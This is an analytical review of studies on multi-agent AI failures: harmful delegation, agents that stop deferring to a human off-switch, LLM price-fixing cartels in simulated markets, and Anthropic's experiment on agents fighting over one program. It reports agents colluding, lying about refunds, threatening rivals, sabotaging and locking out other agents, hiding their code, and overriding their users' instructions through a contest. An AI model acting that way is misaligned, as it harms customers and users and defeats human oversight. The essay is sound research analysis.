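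Part of the increase comes from the experiment's design. The delegating agent's prompt put it under pressure to finish, and without that pressure DeepSeek-V3.2's rate fell to 47%. Ying and colleagues also counted a task as fully executed if the second agent did everything in its instructions, even when the delegating agent had removed the harmful part. GPT-5's full-execution rate rose from 22% to 37%, but it passed on harmful intent in only 2% of tasks, so some of that increase may be harmless work.

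Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, an informal experiment, suggests that how information is divided also matters. Five agents with separate roles had to handle an outage at a simulated service company. Each described the cause in terms of its own job, and the next agent relied on that shortened version, until the company's records no longer mentioned the real cause. The agents didn't correct the records even after all five had received the decisive evidence. A single agent in the same scenario kept the records accurate. Teams also kept accurate records in several earlier set-ups, where giving every agent the same memo was one of the things that made the task too easy. The author searched for a set-up that would produce the failure, so the experiment shows that it can happen but not that it is common.

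### Five models and the threshold claim

If organizational misalignment requires agents that coordinate well, only stronger teams should show an ethics gap. The results of Shen and colleagues seem at first to fit this prediction. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails or format them correctly, and their teams were less effective than a single agent. Opus 4.1 teams worked well enough to produce detailed proposals, and they showed a large ethics gap.

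The other models make this reading harder to defend. GPT-4.1 also showed little gap between teams and single agents, but its single agents already had low ethics scores, so its teams had less to lose. Claude's constitution is an odd standard for OpenAI's models, so Shen and colleagues also graded them against OpenAI's published rules and found differences in only some scenarios. The results for Sonnet 4 are ambiguous. Shen and colleagues describe its gaps as about as large as Opus 4.1's, but their detailed results show similar business scores for teams and single agents under ordinary prompts. Teams scored clearly lower on ethics only when prompts told the agents to ignore ethics.

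The comparison between Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5 is the most informative, because the gap almost disappeared on some tasks. Shen and colleagues analysed it with a regression, which estimates how much each factor adds to a score:

score = task baseline + *gap* × team + *shift* × newer model + *interaction* × team × newer model.

"Team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "newer model" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The gap is therefore the difference between a team and a single agent with Opus 4.1, and the shift is what the upgrade does for a single agent. The interaction is the extra change that the upgrade brings to a team. If it is zero, the upgrade helps teams and single agents equally and the gap stays the same. If it is as large as the gap but has the opposite sign, the gap closes completely. The results for ethics were:

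| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Shift | Interaction | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.066 | +0.438 | −0.045 |
| News articles | −0.142 | +0.213 | −0.000 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | +0.024 | +0.147 | −0.007 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the upgrade acted specifically on what goes wrong in teams. But the results of all three tasks could be explained more simply if the upgrade made the model more cautious in general and single agents had little room to improve in those two tasks. In the consultancy task, single agents running Opus 4.1 averaged 5.75 out of 7 for ethics when they complied with a client's request and 6.86 when they refused, so they could gain at most about 0.2 on the 0–1 scale, while teams could gain much more. Single agents were also close to the maximum in the sepsis task. In the news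 task, where they had room to improve, they improved as much as teams did.

The business scores also point more to increased caution than to better coordination. In the consultancy, the teams lost most of their business points with the upgrade. Their score fell by 0.575, and their advantage over single agents shrank from 0.550 to 0.062. If the newer teams had only become better at passing on constraints, they might have found more plans that were both profitable and acceptable. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the rubric deducts points from any team that declines a harmful request.

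Opus 4.5 is also more capable than Opus 4.1, so the gap could have shrunk because the agents coordinated better, because alignment training made each of them less willing to write a harmful proposal, or both. We can't separate these explanations, because Shen and colleagues did not measure coordination separately from the outcome and the five models differ in developer, skill and training. If we rank the models by skill, the gap is absent for GPT-5-mini, large for Opus 4.1 and small for Opus 4.5, but the drop between the two Opus models could come from a change in training.

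A cleaner experiment would start with one model, change only its alignment training, and check that its teams complete ordinary joint work as well as before. It could also give the teams a rule with no ethical content, such as a page limit. If the newer teams also stayed within the page limit more often, better coordination would be a likely cause. If they improved only on ethical rules, greater caution would be the more likely cause.

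The evidence so far supports only a modest threshold. A team has to exchange messages and finish its work before it can produce an effective but harmful plan, and GPT-5-mini often failed to do both. Above that level, the failures in the transcripts look like poor coordination, so more skill could reduce the problem in capable teams.

### Agents that defer alone but not together

Even if agents pass on every constraint when they divide work, their team can fail if they stop deferring to people. An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it and switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) models an agent that can act at once, wait for a human's decision or switch itself off. If the agent is unsure whether its action would help or harm, it has a reason to wait, because the human can stop a harmful action.

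Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved that this reason can disappear when there are two agents, even if each would wait when alone. In their model, an agent's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human knows the true value but sometimes chooses wrongly, and does so more often the larger a number β is. A single agent waits as long as

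|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive, and a less reliable human makes it less attractive.

In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop either campaign if its agent waits. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. When σ = β = 1, the limit is 0.5, so each agent would wait if the other campaign were off. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their total value is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the campaigns' values when each runs alone.

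Now suppose the first agent expects the second to launch without asking. What matters to the first agent is how much its own campaign would add:

(0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂) − *u*₂ = 0.4(*u*₁ − *u*₂).

By its own estimates, this has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, which lowers the limit for waiting to 0.16. The mean is above that limit, so the agent launches too. If it waited, the manager might mistakenly run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. The second agent reasons likewise, and the only stable pair of choices is for both to launch without asking. If the values of the campaigns added up, the other campaign would cancel out of the calculation and both agents would wait. Agrawal and colleagues show that this result holds for any number of agents, but that it can fail with even small departures from simple addition.

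The agents choose at the same time and can't communicate, so this failure requires no coordination. But it occurs only if each agent predicts what the other will do and works out the consequences. An agent that ignored the other would calculate as if it were alone, and wait. Any threshold here would therefore be in strategic reasoning, not coordination ability. The result is a theorem about idealised agents, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how often it would occur in language models.

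Better coordination could even prevent this failure. By their estimates, the two advertising agents would get 0.39 and 0.40 if both waited, compared with −0.10 and 0.10 if both launched. Both would gain from agreeing to wait, but the agreement would have to be binding, because the first agent could get 0.41 by breaking it. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two national cyber-defence systems that each get 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act. A credible promise to wait would be enough in that case, because a system that acted while the other waited would get only 4.

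## Collusion between competing agents

Like the two advertising agents, sellers that agree on a high price need to trust each other to keep the agreement, but when they keep it, their customers pay too much. Better coordination should therefore make price fixing more common, and a group of agents might need a certain level of skill before it can fix prices at all.

### When a shared price holds

Economists have a standard model of how rivals can keep prices high without an enforceable contract. Suppose that *n* sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and that customers always buy from the cheapest. If everyone charges the agreed price, the sellers share a profit of Π per round and each earns Π/*n*. A seller that charges a cent less takes almost all of Π for one round, but the others then cut their prices to cost permanently, and no seller makes a profit after that.

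Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the sellers care about the future. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar that arrives next round, so a seller with δ = 0.95 values it at 95 cents. Keeping the agreement forever is worth

Π/*n* · (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (Π/*n*) / (1 − δ),

while undercutting is worth Π. The agreement therefore holds only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Three sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.67 to sustain collusion, and eight need at least 0.875, because a seller with a smaller share gains more by taking the whole market.

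This condition assumes that sellers never make mistakes. To see how skill could matter, we can add a chance *e* that an agent slips in any given round, perhaps by forgetting the agreement or misreading a rival's price, and assume that one slip ends the agreement. All *n* agents get through a round without slipping with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. Future profits shrink by that factor each round, so the condition becomes

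δ · (1 − *e*)^*n* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

| Sellers | Lowest discount factor if nobody slips | Highest slip rate the agreement tolerates when δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 3.4% |
| 8 | 0.875 | 1.0% |

Adding sellers weakens a price-fixing agreement in two ways: each seller has a smaller share to lose if the agreement fails, and more agents could break it by mistake. Agents that make such mistakes 5% of the time could collude in groups of up to four. If a better model cut that rate to 1%, groups of eight could collude too. Any skill threshold for price fixing should therefore be higher in markets with more sellers.

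An agreement that is worth keeping under the formula may still not last. If three sellers each slip 11% of the time, their agreement would last only about three rounds on average. The model also assumes that there is no final round, that everyone sees every price, and that agents never forgive a slip, although agents that can talk might repair the damage. It treats slips as independent, but if eight copies of one model always slipped in the same round, they could tolerate a slip rate of about 8% instead of 1%. The formula describes what would be rational for a seller, while language models may keep or break agreements for other reasons.

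### High prices without a conversation

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, showed that language models could keep prices high without exchanging messages. They put two GPT-4 agents in a simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and left itself notes for the next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or that the rival was also an AI.

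Agents set prices above the competitive level under two prompts, each tested in 21 runs. One prompt repeated that the agent should protect profits, and the other said that undercutting a competitor usually brings in more sales. The first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits, even though agents given that prompt said, when asked, that lower prices would sell more. A small change of emphasis therefore altered how much the agents colluded without adding to what they knew about the market.

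The agents' notes suggested that they were avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an early round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to cut or raise their prices after a rival did, with the response fading over several rounds. This response is milder than permanently cutting prices to cost, but it also makes undercutting less attractive.

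These experiments did require a minimum of skill. Fish and colleagues first tested several models as the only seller in a market, because a model has to be able to set prices alone before it can be useful against competitors. They chose GPT-4 because it did best. Their main results also held with the much more capable GPT-5.2. If price fixing between two sellers has an ability threshold, GPT-4 was already above it in 2023, and the skill required may be setting sensible prices more than coordinating with a rival. Early models also colluded on more than prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to sell divided the market between them.

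Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how easily collusion breaks down. They used an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters and told each agent how much to value future profits. Two agents told to value them highly, with a discount factor of 0.95, settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. Two agents told to value only the current round's profits priced competitively, as the textbook condition for collusion predicts.

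The effect of adding sellers was less regular. Three patient sellers reached prices 36% above the competitive level, four reached 11%, and five reached 3%. Two sellers took 195 rounds to settle on a stable high price, three took 208, and four took 542, while five did not settle on one within 1,000 rounds.

If agents never slipped, a discount factor of 0.95 would let up to 20 sellers collude. If they slipped between 3.4% and 5.7% of the time, four could keep an agreement and five could not, which is the pattern Keppo and colleagues found. This is only an illustration, because nobody measured how often these agents slipped, and an undercutting seller in this market doesn't win every customer. The condition also doesn't explain why three sellers charged more than two. Keppo and colleagues read the agents' reasoning as showing uncertainty about what the others would do, not a limit on their ability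 to calculate. If that is right, letting five sellers communicate might help them collude more than giving them a smarter model would.

The price increases for larger groups may also be understated. Three sellers settled at about $2.00 in one run and four at about $1.63 in another. These prices are 36% and 11% above $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Adding sellers normally lowers the competitive price, so prices with four or five sellers could have been further above their own benchmark than a comparison with $1.47 shows.

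Two other comparisons address skill more directly. When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, prices stayed 21% above the competitive level. The larger model set a steady price and the smaller one learned to follow, but the pair took 458 rounds to settle. The weaker partner slowed collusion but didn't prevent it. Testing two small models together would show whether they need a stronger one to lead. Keppo and colleagues also repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, which they describe as more capable. The table shows prices relative to the competitive level.

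| Two sellers | DeepSeek, 32 billion parameters | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one caring only about the current round | +10% | +36% |
| One unable to see the other's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both caring only about the current round | about 0% | −29% |
| Both patient, with an instruction to avoid collusion | – | −29% |

GPT-5-mini kept prices high in conditions that removed most of the effect for the DeepSeek model, which fits the idea that skill makes collusion harder to disrupt. But it also priced far below the competitive level when told to care only about the current round, so it may simply follow instructions more closely, whether they push prices up or down. Adding one instruction moved its prices from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below, a larger change than any difference between the models in this study.

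### What a private channel adds

Anthropic's pricing game used groups of three to eight Claude agents. Agents with a private channel agreed on price floors by the third round. When Anthropic ran the game with no direct communication, the agents could still see one another's prices on a public listings board, and they matched them to the cent.

Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement on a price floor, because sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price under fierce competition. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far the price is above cost, and Anthropic reports no price levels. The channel therefore made the collusion much easier to recognise and probably sped it up, but the experiment can't show how much the channel raised prices.

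Anthropic's results are hard to compare with those for the five DeepSeek sellers, which never settled on a high price. Anthropic does not break down its results by model or number of agents, and it counts matched prices as collusion, which is a looser standard than requiring stable prices above a benchmark. The Claude agents may have colluded in larger groups because they were more skilled, but if most of the collusion happened in groups of three, the two studies would not conflict.

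Other results suggest that collusion without instructions can be erratic. Huang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, report that agents competing for resources frequently coordinate in ways that resemble collusion, and that safeguards on individual agents do not prevent it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes more mixed results from their market experiment. With the baseline prompts, only one run showed signs of collusion, and the results changed with the agents' prompts and personas. The signs were prices that stayed high or kept rising, which can have other causes. The paper hypothesizes that collusion will increase with capability, but this experiment did not test that.

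A market designer can't always control whether agents have a channel to communicate. OpenAI's agents, for example, built their own message board. Prices are also hard to hide because customers need to see them, so removing a private channel may prevent explicit deals but still leave sellers enough information to follow one another's prices.

### Vending-Bench Arena across generations

The longest series of observations comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI safety company Andon Labs. Each agent runs its own vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. The agents buy stock, set prices and can email one another. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so the agents can gain by agreeing to keep prices high, but each can also gain by undercutting the others.

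Claude models before Opus 4.6 often declined to collude, citing ethical reasons. Opus 4.6 then formed a cartel to fix prices, as Futurism reported. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed cartels too, and they also lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. On their own, these results would suggest that collusion appeared once the models became capable enough.

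The next release, Opus 4.8, complicates this account. According to its system card, Anthropic dropped the training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents that Opus 4.7 had received, because it had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still fixed prices, although less often than its predecessors, whereas Anderson writes that the cartels disappeared along with the lies and threats. The deception and the attempts to gain power over competitors did disappear.

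In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether it might get into trouble for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed price, which is the punishment the textbook model relies on. When it refused to collude, it seemed worried about being caught, whereas earlier models had talked about fairness and honesty.

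Removing the training also made Opus 4.8 worse at business, so the change in collusion could partly reflect lower skill. Andon Labs found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 and accepted prices about twice as high. A model that negotiates badly with suppliers may also be worse at organising a cartel. Still, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 on nearly all of Anthropic's general capability tests while fixing prices less often, so price fixing doesn't simply rise with general capability. Separating ability from willingness would require a narrower measure of bargaining skill.

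Collusion increased again with Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which the model competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Despite its attempts to collude, Fable 5 finished last of the three.

Five runs is a small sample, but Andon Labs also tested the two Claude models in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least this large in either direction would still occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 had more chances to collude because it sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, but the share of its emails that were attempts to coordinate was also more than twice that of Opus 4.8.

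In the July 2026 round, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a simulated San Francisco street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they emailed one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices once they learned that they would be competing. According to Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch's account, the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol persuaded the others not to sell below $2.15. Sol then broke the agreement by setting its own price at $2.14.

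The arithmetic is close to the textbook model. At $2.15, each bottle earns a profit of 65 cents, so a seller with a third of the market makes about 22 cents for every bottle sold on the street. At $2.14, Sol makes 64 cents on every bottle if all the customers switch, almost three times as much. Sol itself had proposed the floor, so the undercut was deliberate. Undercutting so early in a year-long game makes sense if the others are slow to respond, or if Sol expected them to break the agreement anyway.

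Skill can therefore strengthen or weaken a cartel. An agent that remembers what it agreed to is a more reliable partner, but one that sees how much it could gain by cheating may be less reliable. A model could be very good at reaching agreements and still produce few lasting ones, so counting proposals or agreements is a poor substitute for measuring the prices customers pay.

These rates may also depend on the agents knowing that the market isn't real. Andon Labs notes that Opus 4.8 often knew it was in a simulation and could use this to justify its behaviour. Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later pursued it in the same run. Agents might be more careful with real customers, but we can't establish that from the simulations.

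### Accepting an unfair advantage

In most of these markets, agents can fail to collude because they don't want to or because they don't know how. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, separated these two causes by offering agents the means to collude. Four agents played either a bluffing card game or a game in which they gathered apples and had to keep a shared river clean. The researchers offered one agent a secret messaging channel or secret strategic hints, and told it explicitly that the tool was unfair to the other players. If the agent accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool became available only if the partner agreed too.

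Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the offers, and only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused. The four smallest models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, accepted every time. Willingness to join a secret alliance therefore doesn't require much skill, though small models may say yes to almost anything. These four also accepted every fair tool that Zeng and Rudzicz offered. When an offer came with an ethical warning, three of the four still accepted more than half the time, while most of the larger models refused.

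The small models also used the channel effectively. In the card game, a player can challenge a claim that it thinks is a bluff. Players in an alliance challenged in 31% of cases, down from 98% without the tools, and their average score rose from about 10 points per game to 32. Almost three quarters of their messages contained promises not to challenge each other. Price fixing in a market of eight may require more skill. But for two players with a private channel and an invitation to collude, any threshold must be below these models' coordination ability.

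Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals prevented most of the alliances that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 tried to form. Both models accepted nearly every offer of secret hints, but chose Claude as their partner at least 95% of the time. Only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's led to a working alliance. With the messaging channel, they chose Claude less often, and GPT-4.1 succeeded in 30% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 23%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's alliances almost always went ahead because it usually chose GPT-4.1 rather than Claude.

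An agent that refuses to collude has more influence in a market where customers buy from the cheapest seller, because it can break a cartel by charging less. If each seller independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to collude, three sellers will all agree 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only 43% of the time. However, copies of one model are unlikely to decide independently. They may all agree or all refuse, so a market loses much of this protection if every company uses the same willing model.

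Refusals also depended heavily on wording. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally instead of calling them unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the secret channel every time and the hints about half the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted neutral offers. A model that refuses to collude in a test may therefore have been responding to the word "unfair", and could still accept if a competitor describes the arrangement as a way to stabilise the market.

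### How much skill explains

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is the broadest attempt to relate collusion to capability. It covers 18 models and tests whether groups of agents work together to defraud people, rather than to fix prices. Newer models had gradually worse safety scores. The laboratory sorts other risks into green, yellow and red zones, but it did not set a threshold for collusion. It regards collusion as a systemic risk, which cannot be assessed from the relationship between model capability and risk alone.

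In the market studies, training and instructions seem to explain more of the variation in collusion among current models than skill does. GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to fix prices, while Fable 5 issued such invitations and did worse in business. In *PROVE*, training nearly eliminated collusion in one model without lowering its task success. Removing business training from Opus 4.8 provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because it also affected skill.

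A communication channel seems to matter less for helping two sellers keep prices high than for helping them make explicit deals, since GPT-4 kept prices high by watching prices. A channel could matter a lot in larger markets, where sellers are less certain what the others will do. But no study here varies the channel, the number of sellers and the model's skill together, so the channel's effect in larger markets remains a guess.

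Collusion probably has a skill threshold that is low for two sellers and higher for many. The evidence for the low threshold is fairly good, because models from 2023 were already above it. The evidence for the higher one is mainly theory and the five DeepSeek sellers that failed to settle on a high price. Anthropic's game would be a good test because it has groups of three to eight. If the theory is right, weaker Claude models should collude in groups of three but fail to in groups of eight, while stronger models that are equally willing to collude should succeed in both.

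## Failures caused by poor coordination

Some collective failures are worst among agents that coordinate badly, which is the opposite of what the threshold claim predicts. In the best-documented case, agents fought over a shared program. The most skilled agents nearly always settled the conflict, but they began to fail in a new way.

### A fight over one program

In Anthropic's conflict experiment, three copies of one model had to rewrite the same Python program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the Python program ran on a fourth. At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

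Agents of every model soon treated the others' changes as deliberate interference. They shut down one another's programs, revoked access and disguised their own code so that rivals wouldn't remove it. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining episodes never settled.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly ended in force or stalemate, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents removed their harmful code, left written apologies and asked for a human to intervene.

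Anthropic attributes the older models' behaviour to a recurring inability to consider others' goals. If an agent's work keeps disappearing, the cause could be a saboteur or a colleague with conflicting instructions. The agent has a reason to negotiate only if it considers the second possibility. If this explanation is right, the sabotage came from poor coordination ability, and the models that were worst at coordinating did the most damage.

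The experiment doesn't separate ability from propensity, though. Mythos 5 may be better at working out what other agents want, or its training may have made it more inclined to make peace. It is unclear whether Anthropic trained it to cooperate.

### Why stronger agents can use force sooner

More capable models are not necessarily better at making peace. Anthropic found that the Mythos models often locked other agents out before resolving the conflict, and it warns that models better at carrying out plans can take forceful action more quickly.

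We can picture each episode as a race between a truce and a lockout. Suppose that agents reach a truce at a rate of *T* per hour, that one agent locks out the rest at a rate of *L* per hour, and that whichever happens first ends the episode. The chance that the agents are still fighting after *h* hours is

e^(−(*L* + *T*)*h*),

and the share of settled episodes that end in a truce is

*T* / (*L* + *T*).

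If both rates are 0.2, a fifth of the episodes are still unsettled after four hours, and the rest are split evenly between truces and lockouts. Suppose a new model has better technical skills but understands other agents no better, so only *L* rises, to 0.8. Then only 2% of episodes remain unsettled, but truces fall from 40% to 20%. The new model settles its conflicts faster, but mostly through lockouts. Real upgrades probably raise both rates, and the result depends on which rises more.

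The final outcomes also hide some of the force. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent locked out the others, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. If a share *v* of lockouts end like this, the share of truces becomes

(*T* + *vL*) / (*L* + *T*).

With equal rates and *v* = 0.96, 98% of episodes end in a truce even though half of them include a lockout. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the Mythos 5 truces followed a lockout. Counting all lockouts, including those that agents later reversed, would measure the harm better.

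Agents may also need less skill if they can announce their plans before they start. *MPAC* (2026) describes a protocol for agents that work for different people. In a demonstration, one Claude agent chose to fix a security flaw and another chose to remove duplicated code. Both plans involved editing two of the same files. A coordinating program detected the overlap and asked each agent separately what to do, and both said the security fix should go first. A typical session took 10 to 15 messages per agent.

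This conflict was much easier to resolve than Anthropic's, since both jobs could go ahead once the agents had agreed on an order. Still, the older Claude models might have fought less if they had learned of one another before losing any work. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) provides 155 coding tasks for studying agents that share code, including agents with requests from different people. Running older and newer models on such tasks, with and without a way to announce plans, would show how much of the improvement depends on skill.

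The agents' permissions matter too. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that the researchers assigned the contradictory tasks and gave the agents full administrative rights. Without those rights, even a very capable agent would find it hard to lock the others out. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but the results don't show how often such fights happen in practice.

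### A truce without the users

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict by agreeing to compare the program's performance in each language and keep the winner. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favor Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". When Rust won, the Go and TypeScript agents abandoned their users' instructions and let it take over the program.

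*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* describes this as a failure of delegation, because two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for. But the instructions were incompatible, so no settlement could have satisfied all three. The larger problem is that the agents made the users' decision for them. One user might have wanted Go because the company's programmers knew it, and a performance test wouldn't measure that. When agents stopped and asked a human to intervene, the users could still make the decision themselves.

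Anthropic counts both kinds of settlement as truces, so the 98% figure overstates how often Mythos 5 handled the conflict well. Anthropic doesn't report how many truces came from contests.

Unlike the sabotage, this failure fits the threshold claim. To settle a conflict by contest, agents have to agree on a test, carry it out and accept the result when they lose. Anthropic describes such contests only for Mythos 5. Better coordination therefore seems to have replaced a destructive failure with a less noticeable one, and an evaluation that measured only sabotage would have shown an improvement and missed the new failure.

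### Facts that a group fails to share

Agents that want the same outcome can still fail if they don't pool what they know. Social psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everybody has point to the wrong answer and the facts that reveal the right one are divided among the group's members.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose between three places of shelter. All four know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill, so it looks like a poor choice. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the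 truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, but no agent can tell this from its own information.

In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, and groups of other models were right 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A coin toss would be right half the time, so most models' discussions led to worse decisions than chance.

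The apparent jump from 36% to 85% may exaggerate the change in the underlying skills. For a group to succeed, the agent with the decisive fact has to press it, and the others have to believe it over the apparent consensus. If both steps are equally likely to succeed, a group needs a 60% chance at each step to score 36% and a 92% chance to score 85%, which is still a large improvement.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview already settled most of their fights over the program within two hours, but only Mythos 5 did well at sharing facts. Avoiding these two failures seems to require different abilities, or at least different amounts of the same one.

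Anthropic concludes that performance on the hidden-profile task rises with model intelligence. Li and colleagues found a less regular pattern among 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. On 65 tasks, groups were right 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Neither a model's size nor its solo accuracy reliably predicted how well its groups did. Anthropic compared models from one company, and its clearest evidence of improvement comes from a single model. Better individual reasoning may do little to help groups until some other ability or habit improves.

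Li and colleagues attribute the failure to agents not asking each other for information. Agents can use a fact once somebody mentions it, but they rarely consider that others may know something they haven't said. On three of the tasks, GPT-4.1 agents were right 1% of the time before discussion and 23% afterwards, compared with 73% when they had all the facts from the start. People had the same problem to a lesser degree, improving from 13% to 39% with discussion, compared with 60% when fully informed.

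More discussion doesn't reliably help. The problem persisted when Li and colleagues varied the prompts and the amount of communication, and it worsened in larger groups. *Consilience* (2026) likewise argues that adding agents or rounds of discussion doesn't guarantee better group reasoning, because a group also has to bring out unshared evidence, consider dissent and judge when a consensus is well enough supported to end the discussion.

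In Li and colleagues' tests, a simple protocol that structured the communication substantially improved results across model families. This suggests that the weaker models could do much of what the task requires but didn't do it unprompted. Anthropic similarly concludes that all its models understand in the abstract that a consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but aren't disposed to act on that knowledge. If so, a developer could make this failure much rarer without a new model.

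### Noticing an unreliable source

Sharing information is useful only if agents can also recognise when it is false. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent received no warning that any source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts said.

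Anthropic compared each model with a policy that trusted every report and with one that had found the liar. The share of the possible gain that a model achieved is

(model − trust everyone) / (liar found − trust everyone),

where each term is a score for the decisions. Newer models achieved a larger share, and their order was the same in four different scenarios. When the agents chose routes, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85% as the lies became more frequent, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

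The gap between those models is 23 percentage points, compared with at least 49 between Mythos 5 and every other model in the hidden-profile task. The smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that the improvement is more gradual, because the scales differ. An agent that trusts everybody still makes many correct decisions. The scouts were also scripts, so the experiment measures the judgement of a single agent and can't show how lies would spread through a group whose members repeat one another's reports.

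The two tasks are most informative together because they expose opposite mistakes. An agent that trusts too readily will do badly with a lying scout, while one that is too sceptical will ignore the only colleague who has the decisive fact. Mythos 5 did well on both, so it seems to be better than earlier models at judging when to trust. Simply becoming more trusting or more suspicious would have helped on one task and hurt on the other.

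### Overfishing and free-riding

Earlier research on shared resources also found that weaker agents failed more often. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake for up to twelve months. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tons.

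If the lake holds *h* tons, the group can take *x* tons without reducing next month's stock as long as

2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*, or *x* ≤ *h*/2.

Five agents can therefore take 10 tons each from a full lake. If they take 12 tons each, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, and the third month's catch empties the lake.

Piatti and colleagues ran this scenario and two equivalent ones, about grazing and pollution, five times each with each model. GPT-4o kept the resource going for twelve months in 8 of 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The eight other models in the main comparison never did, and four of them always used up the resource in the first month. GovSim's results suggest that collective failure always occurs below a threshold of ability, rather than appearing only above one.

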